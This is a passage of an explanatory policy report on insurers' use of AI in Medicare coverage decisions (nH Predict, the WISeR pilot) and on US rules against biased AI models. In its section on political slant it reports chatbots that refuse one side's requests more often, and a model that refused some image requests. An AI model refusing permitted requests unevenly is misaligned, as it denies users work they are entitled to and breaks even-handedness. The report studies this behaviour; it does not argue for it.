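UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not decide coverage. According to the company, a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the forecast to help schedule a review of whether a patient still needs the facility. At the review, the coordinator can approve more days but cannot refuse them. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the forecast.

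Even in this account, the forecast influences when someone asks whether coverage should end, so a patient with a short predicted stay may face the question sooner. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a more serious allegation, reported by the health news outlet STAT, that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. For a 17-day forecast, 1% is about four hours. If the goal applied to the average across many patients, staff would have more room for individual cases but would still have a reason to treat the forecast as a limit.

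*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a case in which, according to the patient's lawyer, nH Predict projected 16.6 days of care and naviHealth issued a denial on day 17. The match suggests that the forecast may have determined the date of the denial, but a good forecast would also often match the day a patient was ready to leave. The patient entered the facility on 3 June 2019, four weeks before UnitedHealth says it began using the tool, so the case probably involved another insurer.

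The subcommittee also found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 8.7% of requests for post-hospital care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. The company's overall refusal rate, the only one it had to publish, rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

These increases coincided with naviHealth's growing role, but they do not establish what nH Predict did. The increases were in refusals to admit patients, while the best-known complaints about the tool concern patients who were already in a facility and lost coverage. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions and that an internal presentation suggesting otherwise was wrong.

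More refusals may also mean better reviewing. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a different model, which approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff, and refusals went up. According to the committee's minutes, this was because staff found evidence against treatment that had been missed in the original review. If so, the model improved accuracy by the insurer's criteria. To check this, an outsider would need the patients' files and a judgement on what care each patient needed.

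### Why reversals on appeal say little

Critics often cite the share of denials that insurers reverse on appeal. In June 2026 the inspector general of the federal health department published a study of 19 companies that together covered 86% of Medicare Advantage members. In June 2024 these companies denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of those appealed, according to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care.

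Out of 10,000 requests, that makes 1,200 refusals and 216 appeals, of which about 205 succeeded. Nobody appealed the other 984 refusals. If every reversed refusal was wrong, at least 17% of all refusals were wrong. If all the unappealed refusals were wrong too, the figure would be 99%. The 95% reversal rate is compatible with anything in between, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while some of the frailest may be unable to.

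The reversals still show harm, since each successful patient had to appeal to get care that Medicare covered. naviHealth handled about half of the requests and refused 14%, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal, DistilINFO reported. But the reversals are weak evidence about nH Predict because, by UnitedHealth's account, naviHealth's coordinators had stopped using it for admissions in May 2023, a year before the period the inspector general studied.

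### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, claiming that it used nH Predict to override the patients' doctors and knew that the model had a 90% error rate. The rate at which denials are reversed on appeal cannot establish that figure, for the reason above, and the case no longer depends on it. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed claims based on the patients' insurance contracts to continue, because the contracts said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

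The court must therefore decide who made the coverage decisions, not whether the forecasts were accurate, and this affects what the patients can find out. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its makers hoped to gain and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement (*Order*, 2026). The company must also disclose projected savings and the work of its internal AI review board. But it may withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it. The patients could win by showing that staff simply followed the forecasts, without learning whether the forecasts were accurate.

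Teachers in Houston succeeded because they could not check the formula that scored them. UnitedHealth's patients would still have a claim if the model were published in full, because their contracts promised a human decision. The case is still far from a verdict. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. In September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota extended one of the patients' deadlines and asked both sides to propose new dates for others.

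### What the states required

States led by both parties have responded with laws about who may deny coverage. The duties in this table come from the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

| Law | Party in control of the state | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (2024) | Democratic | A licensed clinician makes the final decision on medical necessity; state agencies can inspect tools; someone must periodically review their accuracy and reliability |
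| Arizona HB 2175 (2025) | Republican legislature, Democratic governor | A health care provider independently reviews a request before the insurer refuses it |
| Maryland HB 820 (2025) | Democratic | Tools must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances; the state can inspect and audit them |
| Nebraska LB 77 (2025) | Republican, with an officially nonpartisan legislature | AI cannot be the sole basis for a refusal; insurers must disclose its use to patients, providers and the public |
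| Texas SB 815 (2025) | Republican | AI cannot make adverse decisions on medical necessity; the insurance commissioner can inspect tools |

More states were considering bills by early 2026, and KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* counted at least nine with legislation approved or pending. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed letting a state regulator inspect insurers' algorithms and said technology should reinforce "American values". Alex Bores, a Democratic legislator in New York, argued that patients already found insurers' answers inscrutable and would gain nothing from software whose decisions couldn't be explained. They used different moral language, but both objected to opaque models, and inspecting a model could show whether the objection was justified.

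Insurers opposed many of these bills. Their trade group AHIP called for a consistent national approach and criticized Rhode Island's bill, which passed one chamber in 2025 and failed in the other. Another trade group said that dealing with a patchwork of laws took time away from getting patients the right care. Politicians from both parties also opposed some of the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a Democrat, signed some limits but vetoed a broader bill that would have required insurers to disclose their use of AI on request. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 against most state AI laws. The American Medical Association supported state regulation, and 61% of doctors in its 2024 survey worried that insurers' use of AI was increasing refusals.

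Most of these laws rely on a human reviewer, and insurers can often comply without changing much. In a 2025 survey by state insurance commissioners, 68% of companies selling individual medical insurance said they were using or exploring AI to approve prior-authorization requests, and only 12% said the same about refusing them. If those answers are accurate, a ban on refusals by AI alone affects few companies. An insurer can let software approve the easy requests and point staff to the doubtful ones, as in UnitedHealthcare's 2021 test, while a human still makes every refusal.

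The laws would have more effect if they specified what the human must do. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the bills he had seen required a human to approve the software's proposal but did not define how much review was enough. He expected reviewers to become lazy and accept the software's proposals. A stronger rule could require reviewers to record their own decision before seeing the software's, or require the insurer to report how often reviewers disagree with the software.

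Fewer rules require testing the tools. California's requirement is the clearest in the table, but it doesn't define accuracy. An insurer could test a tool by comparing its forecasts with past lengths of stay, and a tool trained on stays that were cut short would pass. A better test would have independent doctors judge a random sample of approved and refused requests without seeing the insurer's decisions. This would also cover patients who never appeal.

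Schwarcz thought it unclear how much effect the laws would have. States cannot regulate the self-insured plans that many employers use, and federal law displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage, where insurers use nH Predict. Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions on each person's circumstances and to have a physician or other qualified professional review refusals made on medical grounds. UnitedHealth says it already works this way. Researchers will struggle to measure the effect of these rules unless insurers report refusals by type of care, because an overall refusal rate can hide a sharp increase in refusals for one service, as UnitedHealthcare's did.

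### A pilot that pays for savings

In January 2026 the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot of prior authorization for traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers services such as steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Six technology companies review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

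CMS has a reasonable case for the pilot. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, which gives doctors a reason to provide more, and the agency cited an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste. It chose services that it considered prone to fraud or of little value to patients, and it did not change what Medicare covers. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson's article in *Newsweek*, describes the safeguards. A human clinician must review every refusal, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Companies that score badly on quality also earn less.

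The main objection is that these companies receive a percentage of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim. Unpaid claims are a proxy for avoided waste, but they also include necessary care that a company wrongly refused or delayed until the patient gave up. Suppose a company earns 10% of savings and wrongly refuses 100 treatments costing $1,000 each. If patients appeal as rarely as they do over nursing facility denials, 18 will appeal and about 17 will win. The company will lose its share for those 17 and keep $8,300 for the other 83. The quality scores could reduce that reward, but only if they detect errors that patients do not appeal.

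Human review made a difference in Texas. *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (Medicare Policy Initiative, 2026) cites *Washington Post* figures showing that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had failed initially. This is better evidence for human review than anything in the dispute over nH Predict, although it covers one state over a short period. It also means that the first stage delayed many requests that deserved approval.

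The launch went badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records, and the letters it obtained show that CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the deadline was three days. Arizona's contractor had sent no letters, and Ohio's had missed an extended deadline for its online portal. The New Jersey company accepted full responsibility, and the Arizona company said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews. An April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that had previously taken about two weeks to complete.

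Use of the targeted services fell in the first six months. A study in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), compared the six states with the rest of the country. Patients received steroid injections 15% less often than trends elsewhere would predict, and the other targeted services nearly 20% less often. Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) notes that services outside the pilot showed no significant change. This makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop.

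Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the team could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, so the pilot's supporters can count all of it as savings and its critics as harm. The declines were largest in the first three months, when the companies had the backlogs and broken systems described in the letters, so some of the early drop may reflect delay more than judgement about patients' needs. But use remained lower in the next three months.

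### The House committee and the Senate

Democrats opposed the WISeR pilot from the start, and for a while some Republicans joined them. On 9 June 2026 the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee adopted by voice vote an amendment to ban spending on WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. Healthcare Dive described the vote as unanimous. Five weeks later, the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot.

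| | House committee, 9 June | Senate, 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lois Frankel (Democrat), working with Andy Harris (Republican) | Ron Wyden and other Democrats |
| Proposal | A spending ban inside a larger amendment | Repeal of the pilot on its own |
| Record of votes | None by name | Every senator's vote |
| Outcome | Adopted | Rejected |

The difference in sponsorship probably mattered. Frankel said that the ban came from her work with Harris, and Robert Aderholt, the Republican chair of the relevant subcommittee, called the amendment bipartisan. Wyden's resolution had no Republican sponsor. When he introduced it, he said in the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Senate Democrats Take Action to Roll Back Trump AI Care Denial* that a vote would show Democrats on the side of seniors and Republicans on the side of insurers' worst abuses. To vote for the resolution, a Republican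 who disliked the pilot would have had to endorse that contrast.

The procedure also made the House vote easier for Republicans. The ban was one item in a package of changes that Aderholt offered, so members could accept the package without a strong view on WISeR. The previous year's final spending law had left out a similar House committee amendment, and members could expect this one to be dropped too. Wyden instead used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress repeal an agency's rule by simple majority, without a Senate filibuster. He could use it because the Government Accountability Office had found in May that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress. Repeal under that act would also have barred CMS from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation, whereas a spending ban needs renewal.

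Partisan publicity, with every vote on record, may have hurt the repeal. Growing publicity about the pilot's failures does not explain why Republican support disappeared, because it should have helped the critics. Later in June, CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reported on the problems, and Democrats wrote to CMS asking for more data.

Loyalty to the president is another likely reason, since the repeal targeted his administration's programme. Republicans were still willing to challenge private insurers over the same practice. On 15 July, the day before the Senate vote, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote jointly to UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana to demand records on their refusals and use of AI. The same day, a House committee voted 42–0 for a bill on prior authorization in Medicare Advantage, as Medical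 Economics' *Doctors cheer payment bill as Senate keeps AI prior auths in Medicare* (2026) reported.

The evidence for loyalty is still circumstantial, because the two votes took place in different chambers and nobody voted in both. Loyalty, the sponsors and the procedure also all pushed Republicans in the same direction, so this evidence is not enough to separate their effects.

The Medicare Advantage bill is an exception to the idea that blocking a programme takes less agreement than writing a rule. It would require insurers to use an electronic approval process and report their refusal rates to the government. It had 297 sponsors in the House and 71 in the Senate, and its supporters included groups representing doctors, patients and insurers. Insurers could accept it because it left prior authorization in place, and the Congressional Budget Office had found that an earlier version would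 not affect federal spending. Supporters of the WISeR repeal had no new rules to negotiate, but they needed Republicans to reject a programme that their own president's administration had started.

### WISeR at the end of 2026

WISeR is still running. The House spending bill that contained the ban stalled, and Congress instead passed a stopgap law that does not restrict the pilot. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try to add the ban to its replacement. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, but they would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Without a change in the law, the pilot can continue until the end of 2031, and CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services.

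## Biased models: discrimination rules and neutrality rules, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, Republicans and Democrats have both complained that hidden choices bias social media and chatbots, and each side has written rules against the bias it fears. People who distrust these systems more often suspect the companies' political motives than the profit motive that patients suspect when they distrust an insurer's software.

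The first rules applied to social media. In 2021 Florida restricted platforms' power to ban political candidates, and Texas barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of the views they expressed. Republicans in both states accused the platforms of censoring conservatives. Democrats in Congress worried more about what the platforms promoted. A bill from Representatives Tom Malinowski and Anna Eshoo would have removed a platform's legal immunity when its algorithm amplified material connected to terrorism or civil rights violations, but Congress did not pass it.

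The Supreme Court struck down neither the Florida nor the Texas law in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It sent both cases back because the appeals courts had not examined everything the laws might cover. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, treated a platform's choice of which posts to show as expression protected by the First Amendment, and rejected Texas's aim of correcting the balance of opinion. She warned against governments changing private speech to achieve their "own conception of speech nirvana". The Court left open whether the same protection covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a platform expresses anything when it leaves the decisions to AI.

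Two newer rules do not regulate what platforms show. A Colorado law, signed six weeks before the ruling, regulated AI used in decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The Trump administration's rule relied on the government's power to choose what it buys.

### Colorado's law and the president's order

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, meaning that their output assisted in a decision and could change it. It required developers of these systems, and the "deployers" who used them, to take reasonable care to protect people from *algorithmic discrimination*. The bill defined this as unlawful differences in treatment or impact that disfavoured people because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. The definition therefore included *disparate impact*, a difference in results between groups, even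 if nobody intended it.

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy large language models, the technology behind chatbots, only if the models follow two principles. Their answers must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty ("truth-seeking") and must be nonpartisan ("ideological neutrality"). In December, White House budget director Russell Vought turned these principles into contract requirements in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

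Some of the Colorado details in this table come from the trade publication HR Dive and from the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed to challenge the law.

| | Colorado SB 24-205 | Executive Order 14319 and memo M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes or substantially influences important decisions about people | Large language models that federal agencies buy, except in national security systems |
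| Forbidden tilt | Unlawful differences in treatment or impact | Untruthful answers; responses manipulated in favour of "ideological dogmas" |
| Role of intent | None: companies must guard against risks they know of or could reasonably foresee | Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgements |
| Exception | Efforts to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination | Judgements that users ask for or can readily see |
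| Testing | Deployers assess each system's impact every year, and within 90 days of a modification | Agencies may ask for the results of a vendor's own bias tests |
| Disclosure | To deployers, the public and the state attorney general | Basic documents for every purchase; training methods and standing instructions if an agency wants them |
| Penalty | Up to $20,000 per violation | Loss of the contract, with the vendor paying to remove the model |
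| End date | None | The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it |

Neither rule required a model to reach a particular score on a fairness test. In Colorado, a developer that made the required disclosures and met certain other conditions was presumed to have used reasonable care, according to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. The executive order relies on disclosure even more. Vendors can meet its demand for openness about ideological judgements by sharing a model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that its maker adds to every query. One sentence of the order, read literally, would allow a model with built-in partisan judgements if users can readily see them, although the sentence before it requires models to be neutral.

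The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma. The memo repeats the neutrality principle almost word for word but omits the example, so its wording applies equally to a model with a conservative slant. The memo also invites agencies to ask whether a vendor has changed a model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. A company that adjusted its model for Colorado might have had to report this to a federal customer as possible evidence of bias.

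### The case for each rule

Supporters of Colorado's law wanted companies to look for discrimination before it harmed anyone. A rejected job applicant rarely knows how a model treated other applicants, but the model's developer can test it on thousands. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan ran such a test for *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They had three language models match résumés to job descriptions, changing only the names on the résumés. The models significantly favoured names associated with White people over those associated with Black people in 85.1% of the comparisons. These were openly available models rather than products that employers had bought, so the figure doesn't estimate discrimination in actual hiring.

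People with this concern see the executive order as an instruction to stop correcting a real problem. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that count as DEI when developers build them into AI. A cautious vendor might respond by removing accurate information about discrimination along with propaganda. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) called the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

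The administration begins its case with examples of bias corrections that went wrong. The order describes an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in images because its developers had trained it to put diversity ahead of accuracy. xAI's complaint identifies the model as Google's Gemini. The order also cites a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of White people but produced them for other races. A user who asked for a picture of the Founding Fathers got an inaccurate one and could not see that the developers' training choice had caused the error.

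Federal officials think Colorado's law would have spread this problem to decisions about jobs and loans. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) connects the federal challenge to President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, which set up a task force to sue states and singled out Colorado. According to the order, the ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results to avoid differences between groups. Whether it would have done so depends on how a company removes those differences.

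### Two ways to close a gap in hiring

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and a model recommends 50 from group A and 35 from group B. Group B's selection rate is 70% of group A's. A rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978 counts a ratio below 80% as evidence of disparate impact. Colorado's law had no such threshold and covered only unlawful impact, so an employer might have defended the gap by showing that the model measured something the job required.

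The employer could lower the passing score for group B alone until the model recommended 40 of its members, which would bring the ratio to 80%. Two applicants with the same score could then get different recommendations because of their group. In its complaint against Colorado, the Justice Department calls this "demographic calibration" and argues that the threat of liability would push companies towards it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026).

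Alternatively, the employer could examine the model's inputs. Suppose the model marks people down for gaps in their employment, which are more common in group B but do not predict job performance. Without that input, it might recommend 48 people from group A and 42 from group B, a ratio of 87.5%. The same rule would apply to everyone, and the predictions would be no less accurate. The department's objection is a good one against the first repair but not the second, and a duty of reasonable care could have led companies to make either.

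Sometimes the second repair is not available because the groups differ in the quality the job needs, perhaps because one had worse schools. The employer must then accept unequal results or apply unequal standards. Testing cannot settle which is fair, just as it could not settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS.

### Measuring political slant

Early studies measured chatbots' political slant with the questionnaires people take to find out where they stand politically. In *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 such tests to 24 conversational models, and most of their answers came out left of centre. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, did not show the same slant. This suggests that the slant comes from the later training that turns base models into assistants, but the base models often answered incoherently, so Rozado treated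 the comparison as inconclusive. He also showed that a modest amount of extra training could move a model left or right.

Questionnaires are a poor guide to what users see, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot to tick "agree" or "disagree". Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models' answers changed when they could respond in their own words, and also when questions were slightly reworded. A model might therefore look left-wing when forced to choose an answer but decline to take a side in conversation.

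Another method is to ask the public. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, showed about 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. This agreement makes it hard to dismiss the slant as a Republican grievance. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people judged the answers to be less slanted. But perceived slant is also a proxy target, and a model trained to minimise it could learn to sound balanced about questions that have a clear factual answer.

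The budget office's memo mentions *prompt pairs*, which ask a model for the same kind of help with opposing political positions, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and one for looser laws. Testers compare how willingly and how well the model does each task. If it refuses 4 of 100 left-wing requests and 16 of the 100 matching right-wing ones, the gap is 12 percentage points. A questionnaire or the model's stated opinions would not have revealed this gap.

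Anthropic used this method in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The company rated its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed in 94% of pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the grader, so a rival could reasonably want an outsider to repeat it. The small gaps at the top mean little. All five companies worked in the same country with much of the same public text, so the large gap between Llama and the others suggests that developers' choices matter. These results apply only to models from 2025, because further training or a new system prompt can quickly change a model's slant.

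xAI's complaint presents Grok as an exception to its rivals' bias, but some of its evidence could be evidence of ordinary mistakes. In one example, a blogger told four chatbots that a petrol station was 100 feet away and asked whether to walk or drive there to get petrol for the car. Only Grok said to drive. xAI suggests that the others had "some form of eco-bias". They may simply have overlooked that the car has to be at the pump. A tester could find out by asking whether to walk or cycle to a nearby shop that is going to repair the bicycle. If a model again said to walk and leave the bicycle at home, its problem would be careless reasoning and not environmental politics.

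The complaint also cites a survey by the Crime Prevention Research Center, which concluded that every major chatbot had a liberal bias on gun control. Only Grok and one other system disagreed with the claim that murder rates had fallen in some countries because of a ban on guns or handguns. That is an empirical claim about the effect of a law, and which party likes a chatbot's answer does not establish whether the answer is true.

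### Whether a neutral model is possible

Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* that no model can be fully neutral. The text a model learns from reflects the people who wrote it, and the people who rate its answers have their own views. Neutrality also depends on the range of opinion used as a reference. An answer halfway between America's two parties on health insurance would be well to the right of most European conservatives. Refusing to answer does not solve the problem, because someone has to decide which questions are too political.

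xAI makes much the same argument for its own purposes. Its complaint describes "important value judgments at every stage" of building a model. Developers choose the training data, write examples of ideal answers, tell human raters what to reward, and add filters that block some outputs. As an illustration, the company imagines a developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets and trains a model to name Oklahoma City's star, not Denver's, as the best basketball player. A user would see a confident answer and have no idea that the developer had a favourite team. Grok's own published instructions include similar choices. One tells it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and another tells it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated.

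The two principles in the executive order can also conflict. If someone asks whether people have walked on the Moon, a truthful answer puts one viewpoint at a disadvantage. Few buyers would call that answer partisan, but a truthful answer also disadvantages one side whenever the evidence favours a claim that one party makes more often. A contracting officer would then have to know the correct answer to decide whether the model's answer was truthful or partisan.

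Testing for slant is useful even if no model can be perfectly neutral. A model that refuses one side's requests four times as often as the other's has a fault that its maker can fix. Fisher and colleagues suggest ways to approximate neutrality, such as presenting several reasonable views, disclosing a model's leanings, and keeping a variety of models available. But the impossibility of perfect neutrality is an argument against a law that demands neutrality without specifying a test, because an official could always find some judgement to punish.

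### One complaint, two standards of fairness

The complaint about hidden choices passes the identity test because the same evidence would settle it for both sides. If a developer disclosed its system prompts, its instructions to raters and the effects of each training stage, a civil-rights group and a conservative group could both see whether hidden choices had changed the model's answers. If they had not, both groups would have to withdraw the complaint.

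Their complaints that a model is "biased" fail the test. The hiring model recommended 50 people from one group and 35 from the other. Under Colorado's law, that gap was a possible sign of discrimination even if the model never used race. The Justice Department does not consider the gap wrong in itself. If the employer lowers the passing score for the group with 35 recommendations, the ratio improves, which may satisfy a supporter of the law, but the department considers the lower score discrimination.

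The two standards overlap. Colorado's law covered unequal treatment as well as unequal results, and the executive order condemns discrimination by race or sex. A model that ranks résumés differently when only the names change would fail both standards, as would one that praises the achievements of every race except one. Supporters of the two rules could agree to require paired tests, which compare a model's answers when only the name or group changes, unless they wanted to keep Colorado's exception for efforts to increase diversity. Neither government proposed that compromise to the other, and the dispute went to court.

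### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. Its main argument was that SB 24-205 would force it to change what Grok says about race and other controversial subjects, in violation of the First Amendment. It relied on *Moody* and on its description of model-building as a series of editorial choices. The company also argued that the law was too vague, that it regulated conduct outside Colorado, and that its exception for diversity treated people unequally.

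The free-speech argument is hard to reconcile with xAI's claim that Grok answers "only" to evidence and reason. The more a model's answers express its developer's judgements, the stronger the case for treating them as the developer's speech, and the weaker the claim that they are neutral. A chatbot's essay on racial justice also differs from a score that decides who gets an interview. Colorado regulated AI only when it influenced a decision about a person, and states have long banned discrimination in such decisions, even when an employer expresses them in words. xAI replies that the law's definition covered any content used as a basis for a decision, so the developer of a general-purpose model would have to worry about everything the model produces.

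The United States joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* described this as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities while excusing discrimination meant to advance diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, the head of the department's civil rights division, accused states like Colorado of requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

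The exception for diversity was the part of the law most open to challenge, because it let companies treat people differently by group for an approved purpose. Deleting the exception and keeping the duty to prevent discrimination would have answered xAI's charge that the law favoured one kind of discrimination over another. The Justice Department would still have objected to the duty to prevent unintended disparities.

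No court has ruled on these arguments. The day the United States joined, all sides asked for a pause because legislators might replace the law. A magistrate judge granted it three days later.

### What Colorado removed and what it kept

Colorado's own leaders had wanted to change the law since they passed it. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, expressed "reservations" when he signed it in May 2024. A month later he, Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it. Legislators could not agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed its effective date from February to June 2026. Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, called it "really problematic" that month.

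In May 2026, five weeks after xAI sued, the legislature passed a replacement. Rodriguez was again a lead sponsor, and BillTrack50 (2026) listed a Republican, Mark Baisley, among the bill's six sponsors as it reached the Senate floor. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported broad bipartisan support. The lawsuit may have helped end the deadlock, since no replacement had been introduced when xAI filed it. But two years of criticism from the governor and attorney general, and a deadline at the end of June, would have pressured legislators anyway.

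The table compares the two laws, using the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) and the list of deletions in EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, had wanted to keep the testing requirements.

| Removed | Kept, in some form |
|---|---|
| The duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Notice to people before AI influences an important decision about them |
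| Risk-management programmes | An explanation of the AI's role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision |
| Impact assessments | A way to correct false personal data |
| Reports to the attorney general on discrimination | Human review of an unfavourable decision, where "commercially reasonable" |

Everything in the left-hand column required a company to look for differences between groups or to act on them. The right-hand column gives rights to individuals. A rejected applicant can now learn that a model influenced the decision and can correct a wrong date of employment. The applicant can't correct the score, because the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction. The applicant also still can't see that the model recommended 50 people from one group and 35 from another, because that requires data on all 200 applicants, which nobody has to collect.

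The new law confirms that developers and deployers can both still be liable for discrimination under the state's existing laws, and divides liability between them according to fault. It also voids contracts in which one agrees to cover the other's liability for discrimination. Developers must still tell customers about a system's known limitations, but a developer that has never tested its model for racial disparities has none to report, and so has less to disclose than one that has tested and found some.

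Colorado's definition of human review is stronger than those in most of the health insurance bills. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the original evidence and understand the main factors behind the AI's output, and must not "default to the system output". But health insurers' coverage decisions largely fall outside the law, because it exempts most work by organisations that federal health-privacy law covers, unless the decision concerns employment. Other insurers can comply through an older Colorado statute on their use of algorithms and outside data. That statute bans unfair discrimination, so a rule against biased models survives in one industry.

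California has similar rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's, 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only when software substantially replaces a human, and only to businesses above a certain size. Covered businesses must let people opt out or appeal to a human. Employers are exempt from this duty for hiring tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. Unlike Colorado's new law, this exemption gives employers a reason to test their tools.

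### Enforcement in Colorado

Business and consumer groups are both dissatisfied with the replacement. Weiser's office published draft rules in October 2026 and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied that this promise is not binding and asked for at least 12 months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

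The state has little capacity to enforce the law. Legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, enough for two-fifths of one employee's time. Individuals cannot sue under the new law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if a fix is possible, before suing.

The pause in xAI's case also covers the replacement law. The magistrate judge's order forbids Weiser to investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts final rules to make that request. If Weiser adopts the rules on 1 January, xAI can wait until 29 January, and the court will then need time to decide. The order's wording is not limited to xAI, so Colorado's law will begin with a period in which companies have duties that nobody can enforce.

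Colorado's old law is still a useful target in Washington. Sequeira (2026) reported in July, in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, that a new federal proposal specifically mentioned the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after the state had replaced it.

### How the Energy Department applied the memo

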